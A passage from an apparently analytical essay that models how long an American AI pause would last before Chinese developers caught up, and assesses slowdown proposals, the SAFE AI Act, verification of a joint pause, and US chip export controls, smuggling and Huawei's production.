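L / ((1 − c)(1 − a)) months

| American lead | Half pace, c = 0 | Half pace, c = 0.4 | Full pause, c = 0 | Full pause, c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 10 months | 17 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 8 months | 16 months | 27 months | 8 months | 13 months |
| 11 months | 22 months | 37 months | 11 months | 18 months |

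People who use the black-box model tend to set c to 0 without saying so, because they imagine a rival that goes as fast as it can whatever Americans do. Those who use the differentiated model have to estimate c. The value of 0.4 is within the range of a quarter to two-thirds suggested earlier. With an eight-month lead and a full pause, that range gives 11 to 24 months.

Raising the dependent share, c, from 0 to 0.4 increases every figure by two-thirds. Raising the lead from five months to eight has about the same effect, but analysts have put far more work into measuring the lead than the dependent share.

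### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats c as constant, but Chinese developers could go on distilling existing American models for a while after a pause began. If they kept their full pace for the first four months, and the American lead was eight months and c was 0.4, they would catch up after 10.7 months instead of 13.3.

Published tests may also give the wrong value for L, because they leave out models that laboratories haven't released.

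Steady progress is another assumption behind the table. If leads start to compound once AI automates research, pausing just before that point would give up more than the table shows. A pause would also be most valuable then, because researchers would otherwise have very little time to study each new system before it helped build the next.

The formula accounts for China's loss of American help but not for any other Chinese reaction to a slowdown. Customers and investors might move to Moonshot or Alibaba if American models stopped improving, and the extra money would speed up Chinese development. Chinese regulators might instead feel safe enough to tighten their own rules, as some Chinese scientists would like. But Chinese companies compete with one another as well as with Americans, so under the differentiated model there is no reason to expect them to stop on their own.

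Finally, the formula measures the time until China draws level, which isn't the same as the United States losing the race. If Americans kept building data centres during a pause in training, they could resume with several times as much compute as their Chinese rivals.

### Two opposite mistakes

Suppose an official believes that China is three months behind and needs nothing from American laboratories. Running those laboratories at half pace for a year would look reckless, because China would catch up in six months. With so small a gap, even a few weeks of testing would look too risky. But if the lead is really eight months and China slows by 40% as much as America does (c = 0.4), the lead would shrink by only 3.6 months over the year, leaving America more than four months ahead. The official would have needlessly turned down a year of extra safety work.

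A campaigner could make the opposite mistake by assuming an 11-month lead and a dependent share of two-thirds, which would allow a full pause of 33 months before China caught up. If the lead is really five months and the share a quarter, China would catch up in less than seven months. A laboratory that had planned two years of safety research would by then have done little more than a quarter of it.

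Since nobody knows L or c well, it makes sense to prefer plans that work in all of the table's cases. A three-month full pause would leave Americans at least two months ahead in every case shown. A one-year full pause would lose the lead in four of the six full-pause cases. Americans could also start with a short pause and extend it only if new tests showed that Chinese models were still well behind.

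### Who would have to slow down

Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to "cash in" part of a long lead to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed the government would care about safety, while the Trump administration had shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Another practical problem is that several companies share America's lead over China and are also racing one another.

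Anthropic's delay shows the difference. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is sarcastic about the plan, reports that he called the delay "very substantial". He said the leading American laboratories are usually a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months.

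In six weeks, Anthropic could lose a lot of ground to Google, which had released four frontier models since mid-October. If every American lab had stopped completely for those six weeks, China would have gained about 25 days, assuming c is 0.4. Because the other labs carried on, the American lead over China may not have shrunk at all.

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, had answered the September appeals with "go ahead". KIOS reports that he supported a slowdown by any company whose unreleased models were frightening, but told executives to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected they also feared lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. Marc Andreessen's investment firm objects more directly to binding rules. It warned that California's earlier safety bill would let China take the lead.

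Sacks is right that any company can stop, but if only the most worried one does, the least worried of the others will determine how fast development goes. He may also be right about the executives' motives, but that would not reduce the danger. Using part of the national lead for safety requires all the leading laboratories to slow down together, through an agreement or a law.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to cross common limits until researchers could understand and monitor AI better, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, and more capable models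 generally have lower perplexity. Pachocki did not give a figure for the first limit or a starting date. If only American companies signed, the agreement would become a unilateral pause as soon as they reached the limit.

Amodei wants a law, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes his outline for it, which includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. With c at 0.4, a 90-day wait that stopped all American progress would shorten the lead by 54 days, so an eight-month lead would last through four such waits. The actual loss should be much smaller, because researchers could keep using older models. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the regulators and that large companies would write the rules to keep others out.

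### The SAFE AI Act

A draft bill in Congress could go further. On November 19, 2026, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, set civil penalties, and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

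Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December, reports a more far-reaching power that would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A regulator could then set the value of *a* in the formula. With *a* at 0.95, an eight-month lead would last more than 13 years even if *c* were 0. With *a* at 0.5, it would last 16 months. So we can't judge the objection that China will win from the draft alone, because the outcome depends on how officials would use the power.

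Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, they would not apply until the second half of 2028. By then, the December 2026 estimate of the gap will be long out of date, and a regulator would need new estimates before setting any limit.

Congress may well not pass the bill. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts that Democrats will have some Republican support for AI safety rules when they take control of Congress in 2027. But Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. He prefers the accord that AI executives signed with him in September, which relies mostly on voluntary steps such as safety audits.

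### A pause that both countries could check

Hardly any advocates of a pause want the United States to stop alone. Astral Codex Ten describes PauseAI as the most extreme group in favour of a pause and quotes its main proposal, an international pause under an enforceable treaty that China would also sign. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, but it would not bind Chinese laboratories. The objection that China will win is strongest against a unilateral pause, which has the fewest supporters. It holds against a joint pause only if China would refuse to sign or would cheat.

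Continuations, a personal blog, argues that everyone would gain from a negotiated pause. AI companies would stop spending heavily on data centres while their customers learned to use existing models, and China would have time to build up domestic demand. This is plausible for the American companies, which spend the most, but less convincing for DeepSeek, whose founder wants to reach AGI, or for any Chinese company that expects to overtake the Americans. A treaty would have to bind the Chinese companies through Beijing, and Chinese officials have not offered to stop them.

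To detect cheating, inspectors would need to know where large stocks of chips are and what they are used for. Some safety advocates want electronic tags on chips that would let governments track their location and use. Each country could declare its large data centres, let inspectors count the chips, and use the tags to check that nobody had moved them. Inspectors would also have to tell training apart from ordinary use, since both countries would presumably keep running their existing models.

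Inspectors would have serious difficulty accounting for the chips already in China. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the computing power smuggled into the country is more than five times its lowest, so inspectors would start without knowing how much to look for. Tagging new Nvidia chips would not help them find old ones, and China would have to agree to tag Huawei's.

Verification may not need to be perfect, though. Suppose both countries paused with the United States eight months ahead, and China secretly continued at a quarter of the pace it could manage without American help. With c at 0.4, the secret program would need 8 / (0.6 × 0.25), or about 53 months, to reach the American level, so inspectors would have more than four years to find it. That margin depends on steady progress and could disappear if a small team could use AI to automate its research.

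Chinese leaders would need the same assurance about the United States. A secret American program would start from the frontier of AI development and could reach superintelligence before anyone noticed, so inspections would have to be at least as strict in the United States as in China. Many American politicians would find such inspections harder to accept than a ban on American companies.

Rendall and colleagues add that governments may refuse the monitoring a treaty requires, and that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. In that case, a joint pause would only gain time. They think safety research could help even if no treaty is possible, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. For much the same reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about devices that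 prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### Would a Chinese win be worse than losing control?

Amodei rejects a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he described China as an autocratic surveillance state and the country most likely to overtake the United States. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," he wrote. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that criticises him, lists dangers he foresees, including swarms of armed drones and a worldwide dictatorship that sees everything people do. Yet in 2025, according to AP, he also put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four.

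Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang fear that officials who think losing the AI race is unacceptable would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the three compare this choice to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Rendall and colleagues reply that no country wins if AI escapes human control, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator at home.

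The dispute is partly about values, but the picture of China matters too. Suppose a slowdown cuts the chance of losing control from 15 to 10 percent and raises the chance of a Chinese win by 10 percentage points. The slowdown is then worth doing only if losing control is more than twice as bad as a Chinese win. If it raises the chance of a Chinese win by only 2 points, it is worth doing even if a Chinese win is twice as bad as losing control. Someone who fears a Chinese win more than losing control could therefore still support a short slowdown if the American lead were long enough.

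This comparison leaves out the possibility that China could lose control of the AI it built. Chinese developers would face the same technical problem as Americans, and they could lose control if they cut corners to overtake a paused United States. The Communist Party has a strong reason to prevent this, since it does not tolerate rivals to its power. But Chinese engineers and officials might hide a dangerous result from their superiors to avoid punishment, and foreigners would probably learn of it even later.

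## What each picture implies for export controls

An American pause could last longer if Chinese developers had fewer chips. With an eight-month lead and a dependent share of 0.4, China would catch up after about 13 months of a full pause. If export controls slowed China's independent progress by a quarter, it would take almost 18. People who want time for safety work and people who want to win a race can therefore both favour controls. Both groups face the difficulty that nobody can observe how fast Chinese AI would have advanced without the controls.

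### The rules since 2022

Until 2022, the American government aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned that aim in a speech that September, saying the country had to revisit the idea of keeping merely "relative" advantages (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He called for "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (quoted in ChinaTalk, *New Chip Export Controls Explained*).

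On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for selling China the best AI chips, parts for supercomputers and machines that make advanced chips. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS justified this by saying that China was "rapidly developing exascale supercomputing capabilities" with military uses. (An exascale computer performs at least a billion billion operations a second.) CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) explains that officials had previously asked whether a buyer was likely to use a chip for military purposes, or whether the sale would make America lose its advantage. The new rule in effect wrote the black-box model into law, because a Chinese hospital now needed the same licence as a weapons laboratory.

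BIS tightened the limits a year later. The first rules covered only chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which had slower links. The new rules dropped the condition on link speed. They also applied to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, and set a "presumption of denial", meaning officials would normally refuse a licence.

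*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), presents the official view at the time, that China was seeking advanced chips for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS decided against delaying the 2022 rules by six months because, it said, Chinese buyers would have used the time to stockpile. That was a good prediction, since Chinese companies did stockpile high-bandwidth memory before the controls of late 2024. BIS was less convincing on whether other products would replace American ones. When a member of Congress passed on a warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would do so, BIS replied that it shared concerns about acting alone and would keep the controls focused, but it did not say whether Chinese companies could supply the replacements.

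In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. The rule also restricted the export of closed models' weights, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). A worldwide system makes sense if Chinese buyers can get chips through almost any third country. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

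That decision created new uncertainty about whether Chinese companies had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia without the required licences (Quartz, 2026). On May 31, 2026, BIS told exporters that such subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023.

On January 15, 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on exports to China, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of the H200. BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit for case-by-case review was 21,000, which excludes the B200, with a TPP of about 40,000.

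The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required exporters to show that American customers would not have to wait for chips, and required an American laboratory to test each shipment. China could receive at most half as many units of a chip as American customers had. The bureau wanted to ensure that China's computing capabilities did not exceed America's, a goal close to the relative advantage Sullivan had rejected.

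*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 11, BIS had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then. American officials had set conditions to stop China from taking too many chips, but they had not planned for the Chinese government to hold back purchases.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

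Until November 2026, the controls covered shipping chips but not renting them. On November 16, BIS issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that limit at about 750 H100s or H200s. The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 would take about five months on 750 such chips, so the threshold is low enough to prevent frontier training.

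National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the other main provisions. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already exceed the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027. BIS will review applications case by case. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company and the exporter files monthly reports. The rule also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

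Unlike the earlier rules, the November rule exempts computing power that Chinese companies use only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users. Officials accepted that some of Chinese companies' uses of chips matter little to national security.

### The bills in Congress

Three bills would make export controls stricter and harder for a president to relax. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The bills were not yet law on December 5.

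| Bill | What it would do | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and limit remote access to advanced chips | Chinese developers would gain a lot from the best chips |
| MATCH Act | Restrict more chipmaking machines, after talks with allied countries | Chinese companies can't soon build equally good machines |
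| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track chips sent abroad | Smuggling is large enough to matter |

Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the first version of the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January. That version gave Congress 30 days to block a licence. Accounts of the new version differ, and Lau and colleagues call its ban permanent.

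The MATCH Act would ban sales to China of all the Dutch company ASML's immersion lithography machines, which print fine circuit patterns onto silicon. Congressional negotiators softened the part about repairs, so companies could service restricted machines already in China if they got American permission. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, so the Dutch government has a considerable interest in the outcome of the talks with allies.

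### One estimate, opposite advice

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 gave both sides of the chip debate new arguments. Within days, Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this success made controls more important. In his account, the cost of reaching a given level of AI ability falls about fourfold a year, and DeepSeek's low costs were roughly on that trend. He argued that developers spend such savings on better models, so total spending keeps rising. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. He wrote that there would be two AI superpowers if China could get those chips, but that the United States and its allies might take a growing lead if it couldn't.

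Jensen Huang of Nvidia drew the opposite conclusion from China's progress, calling the controls a failure in May 2025. A few weeks earlier, he had said of Chinese competitors, "We're very, very close." Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, quote that remark and report his statement that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to 50 percent, from about 90 percent before the controls. If Chinese companies can soon supply everything China needs, a ban costs Nvidia its sales and achieves little.

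Amodei meant that Chinese models were close, while Huang meant that Chinese chips were. Blablová and Rahman agree that the best Chinese chip improved from about a tenth of its Western rival's speed in 2018 to a third in 2025. But more than 90 percent of the 130 notable Chinese language models they examined, released from 2017 to 2024, were trained on Western hardware. Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered around a million chips to China. Chinese buyers paid three times as much for smuggled Nvidia servers in 2026 as a year earlier, which they would not have done if Chinese chips had been close substitutes.

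Amodei's argument also has a weakness, because chips may matter less than he thought. Chinese laboratories have stayed three to seven months behind American ones with a small fraction of their computing power. He could reply that chips matter more as training runs get bigger. His forecast can soon be tested. In early 2026 China had access to almost three million H100-equivalents, but they were spread across many companies and several countries, and no single developer had close to that many.

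### The hidden premises

Someone who hears that China is close can't decide what to do about chips without answering at least three further questions.

Whether a chip ban helps the United States depends partly on when AGI will arrive. Suppose a ban sets Chinese developers back by five months now, but the extra effort it provokes lets China make chips as good as Nvidia's in 2033 instead of 2036. If AGI arrives in 2028, the five-month delay matters, because China's better chips will come too late to make a difference. If AGI is 15 years away, the ban will have ended the American lead in hardware three years early in exchange for a brief delay that no longer matters. Amodei's argument therefore depends heavily on his timetable.

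The effect of export controls also depends on how far compute decides who leads. If methods matter more, or Chinese developers can distill what they need from other models, controls will hurt Chinese developers' customers more than their best models. Controls could still matter in a race over diffusion, because serving hundreds of millions of users takes a lot of chips.

The remaining question is whether selling chips keeps China dependent. Selling gives Washington leverage only if Chinese companies would struggle to switch and American officials are willing to cut them off. But every threat of a cutoff gives those companies a reason to prepare for one. Companies might accept the risk to get better chips, but Beijing evidently was not willing to when it held back the H200s. A black-box analyst, who treats China as a single actor, would miss this disagreement, although the policy of selling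 depends on the companies getting their way.

### McGuire and the loopholes

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the controls have let chips through because officials left gaps in them and relied on companies to police themselves. His main example is Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of sending chips to China. McGuire writes that Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singapore company three weeks after BIS extended the controls to Chinese-headquartered firms in 2023, and that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days later. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, then bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence to sell to it because it was Singaporean on paper. McGuire also points out that Chinese firms inside the United States can still buy AI chips without a licence.

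He welcomed the November rule and expected Congress to pass the three bills by the end of the year. He expects Chinese buyers to find and use every gap in the rules, and the history of the rules mostly supports this view.

A critic can reply that McGuire counts the chips stopped, but the purpose of stopping them is to hold back Chinese AI. BIS has repeatedly closed gaps in the controls since 2022, and the best Chinese models have never fallen much more than a year behind. Better policing of foreign sales also does nothing about the chips Huawei makes in China. The MATCH Act addresses Huawei's production but would need Dutch and Japanese cooperation, or a willingness to impose American rules on allied companies.

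### Sacks and displacement

David Sacks would rather have Chinese developers use American chips than help Huawei grow. This argument requires Nvidia's sales to displace Huawei's. If Nvidia sells China S units of computing power and a fraction d of them replace chips that Huawei would otherwise have made, China's net gain is

S × (1 − d)

Let d be the share of Nvidia's chip sales to China that replace Huawei sales. Huawei loses a sale for each chip in that share, and China gains only the rest, which is nothing when d is 1 and everything it buys from Nvidia when d is 0.

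In 2026, d was probably close to 0. A memory shortage limited how many chips Huawei could make, and Chinese companies wanted more than it could supply. Nvidia could have sold hundreds of thousands of H200s without leaving Huawei's chips unsold.

The better argument for Sacks's position is that selling Nvidia chips to China could slow the improvement of Huawei's software for years, even if Huawei still sold every chip it made. Huawei's programming tools are less mature than Nvidia's, so it has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to adapt their programs to its chips. Every company that switches finds and reports bugs, which makes the software slightly better for the next one. But ByteDance and Tencent had planned to use Nvidia chips for training and Huawei's for running models, so Chinese companies would probably still improve Huawei's software somewhat.

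### Triolo and the costs

Paul Triolo opposes the export controls as a whole. In The Cairo Review, he estimated the costs to chip and equipment companies, many of them American or from allied countries, at hundreds of billions of dollars, and warned that lost revenue would cut their research budgets. He also blamed the controls for Chinese limits on rare earths. He thinks American officials fixated on a hypothetical decisive advantage and ignored what AI could do for Chinese health care or clean energy.

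He disputes the military justification for export controls by distinguishing between different actors in China. He argues that the companies with the best models are civilian and have little or no connection to the armed forces. He adds that no Chinese military supplier would send sensitive data to a rented data centre abroad.

Triolo is probably right about the data, but China's armed forces could still benefit from chips rented abroad. A civilian company can train a general model on rented chips in Malaysia, using no military data, and bring the weights back to China. The armed forces could then run the model on their own computers. Many Chinese companies publish their weights, so the armed forces could download those without asking.

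He also predicted in 2025 that the controls would keep blocking international work on AI safety. But the US and China resumed their talks in 2026, with most of the controls still in force. The controls may still have made those talks slower or less ambitious.

Graylin, who has written with Triolo, takes a more moderate position. He would limit controls to military uses and the most dangerous weapons, though he admits that broader controls could gain time in a war. Under his approach, BIS would again have to distinguish military from civilian buyers, which it largely gave up trying to do in 2022.

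### How to tell whether the controls work

Graylin argues that denying China chips fails, since Chinese models closed most of the gap with American ones while Washington tightened the controls. Even if he is right about the gap, the relevant comparison is with how China would have done if it could have bought every chip it wanted, not with how it did in the past.

Suppose again that better chips and methods together multiply a developer's effective compute by ten each year. Controls that halved Chinese developers' compute would set them back by 3.6 months (log 2 / log 10 = 0.30 of a year). A laboratory that would have been two months behind would be between five and six months behind. The gap could have shrunk from a year to that level even while the controls were working as intended, because distillation and better engineering were narrowing it.

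China's share of the world's compute is a more direct test, because the controls restrict chips. That share has fallen, according to Epoch AI. But American companies also spend about five times as much on AI as the largest Chinese ones, so China's share might have fallen without any controls. Black-market prices help separate the two explanations, since a company that simply wanted fewer chips would not pay smugglers triple the price. However, Beijing itself caused part of the 2026 shortage, so the American controls don't account for all of it.

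Chinese developers have said that they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model was trained with less compute than the leading closed models and therefore had less knowledge of the world. This explanation fits what researchers know about training, and DeepSeek had little reason to advertise a weakness, although a developer could blame a shortage for other failings.

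Companies' actions are usually better evidence than their statements. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve capacity in foreign data centres before the November rule. They would have had little reason to do so if Huawei's chips had been good enough and plentiful.

The growth of Chinese chipmaking is harder to interpret because the controls gave Huawei more customers while making its chips harder to produce. Huawei's output rose from about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024 to an estimated 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but some of the apparent growth in Chinese chipmaking came from Taiwan. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC made more than two million dies for Huawei's shell companies after the controls began. They also report that fewer than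 half of SMIC's advanced chips worked, compared with 90 percent at TSMC for the same generation. Without the controls, Huawei could have ordered openly from TSMC and might have made far more chips, though it would have had to compete with Nvidia to sell them.

There is good evidence that the controls reduced China's computing power, but weaker evidence about how much they delayed its models. Unless Chinese laboratories would otherwise have overtaken American ones, the delay can't be larger than the present gap between them, so it is probably months rather than years.

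The November rule may be a better test. Rented chips made up more than a third of China's compute in early 2026, and the operators of large foreign data centres need licences by mid-February. If BIS refuses most of the licences and Chinese models fall further behind over the following year, the rented chips probably mattered. If little changes, either Chinese developers can manage with fewer chips or they have found another way to get them.

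### What the H200 sales would have changed

The effect of banning H200 sales to China depends on smuggling and Huawei's production. Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, 60 percent of them through legal H200 sales. Without those sales, the total would be 128,000. The last two columns show the totals if smugglers replaced every lost chip, or if Huawei produced as much as Epoch AI later estimated.

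| Source, in B300-equivalents | Forecast | No H200 sales | No H200 sales, five times the smuggling | No H200 sales, Epoch AI's figure for Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s | 192,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Huawei | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 352,000 |
| Smuggled or made illegally abroad | 48,000 | 48,000 | 240,000 | 48,000 |
| Total | 320,000 | 128,000 | 320,000 | 400,000 |

A 60 percent cut in new chips would reduce China's total compute for training by much less, because China also has the chips it acquired earlier. If it started with 2.8 million H100-equivalents, the forecast would have raised its total to 3.6 million, and losing the H200s would leave it with about 3.1 million. That 13 percent loss would set China back about three weeks if effective compute grows tenfold a year. If only new chips counted, because the old ones were worn out or serving customers, the delay would be almost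 five months. The delay is probably closer to three weeks for China as a whole, but it could be much longer for a start-up that was waiting for H200s to build its first large cluster.

Companies would feel the loss sooner in running models. A company with too few chips must choose between serving users and doing research, and users complain immediately. The H200 is especially useful for running models because its memory is faster than the H100's. Without it, Chinese companies would have to raise prices, limit how long their agents can work on a task or offer smaller models. They might also turn away foreign customers, which Americans who worry about Chinese models spreading abroad would welcome.

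The effect on AI diffusion inside China would be smaller at first. A factory can run a modest open-weight model on weaker chips, and a rural clinic with paper records faces more basic obstacles to using AI than a shortage of H200s. The effect would grow as businesses moved from chatbots to agents, which use far more computing power per task.

The table also shows a limit to Sacks's argument. Grunewald expected Huawei to make only 80,000 B300-equivalents that year, so even if Nvidia had sold 192,000 and taken all of Huawei's customers, China would have had a net gain of 112,000.

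To make up for the missing H200s, smugglers would have had to bring in five times as much as Grunewald expected. Huawei produced more than four times his forecast, which was enough to make up for them if its chips are judged by peak speed. If those chips do only half the useful work that their peak speed suggests, China's total without H200s would be 224,000, 30 percent below the original forecast.

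Huawei's higher output also makes the H200 decision less important. In the forecast, H200s made up 60 percent of China's new chips. With Huawei's estimated production, they would have made up only about a third. If Huawei keeps growing, American limits on selling chips will matter less each year, and limits on chipmaking machines and memory will matter more.
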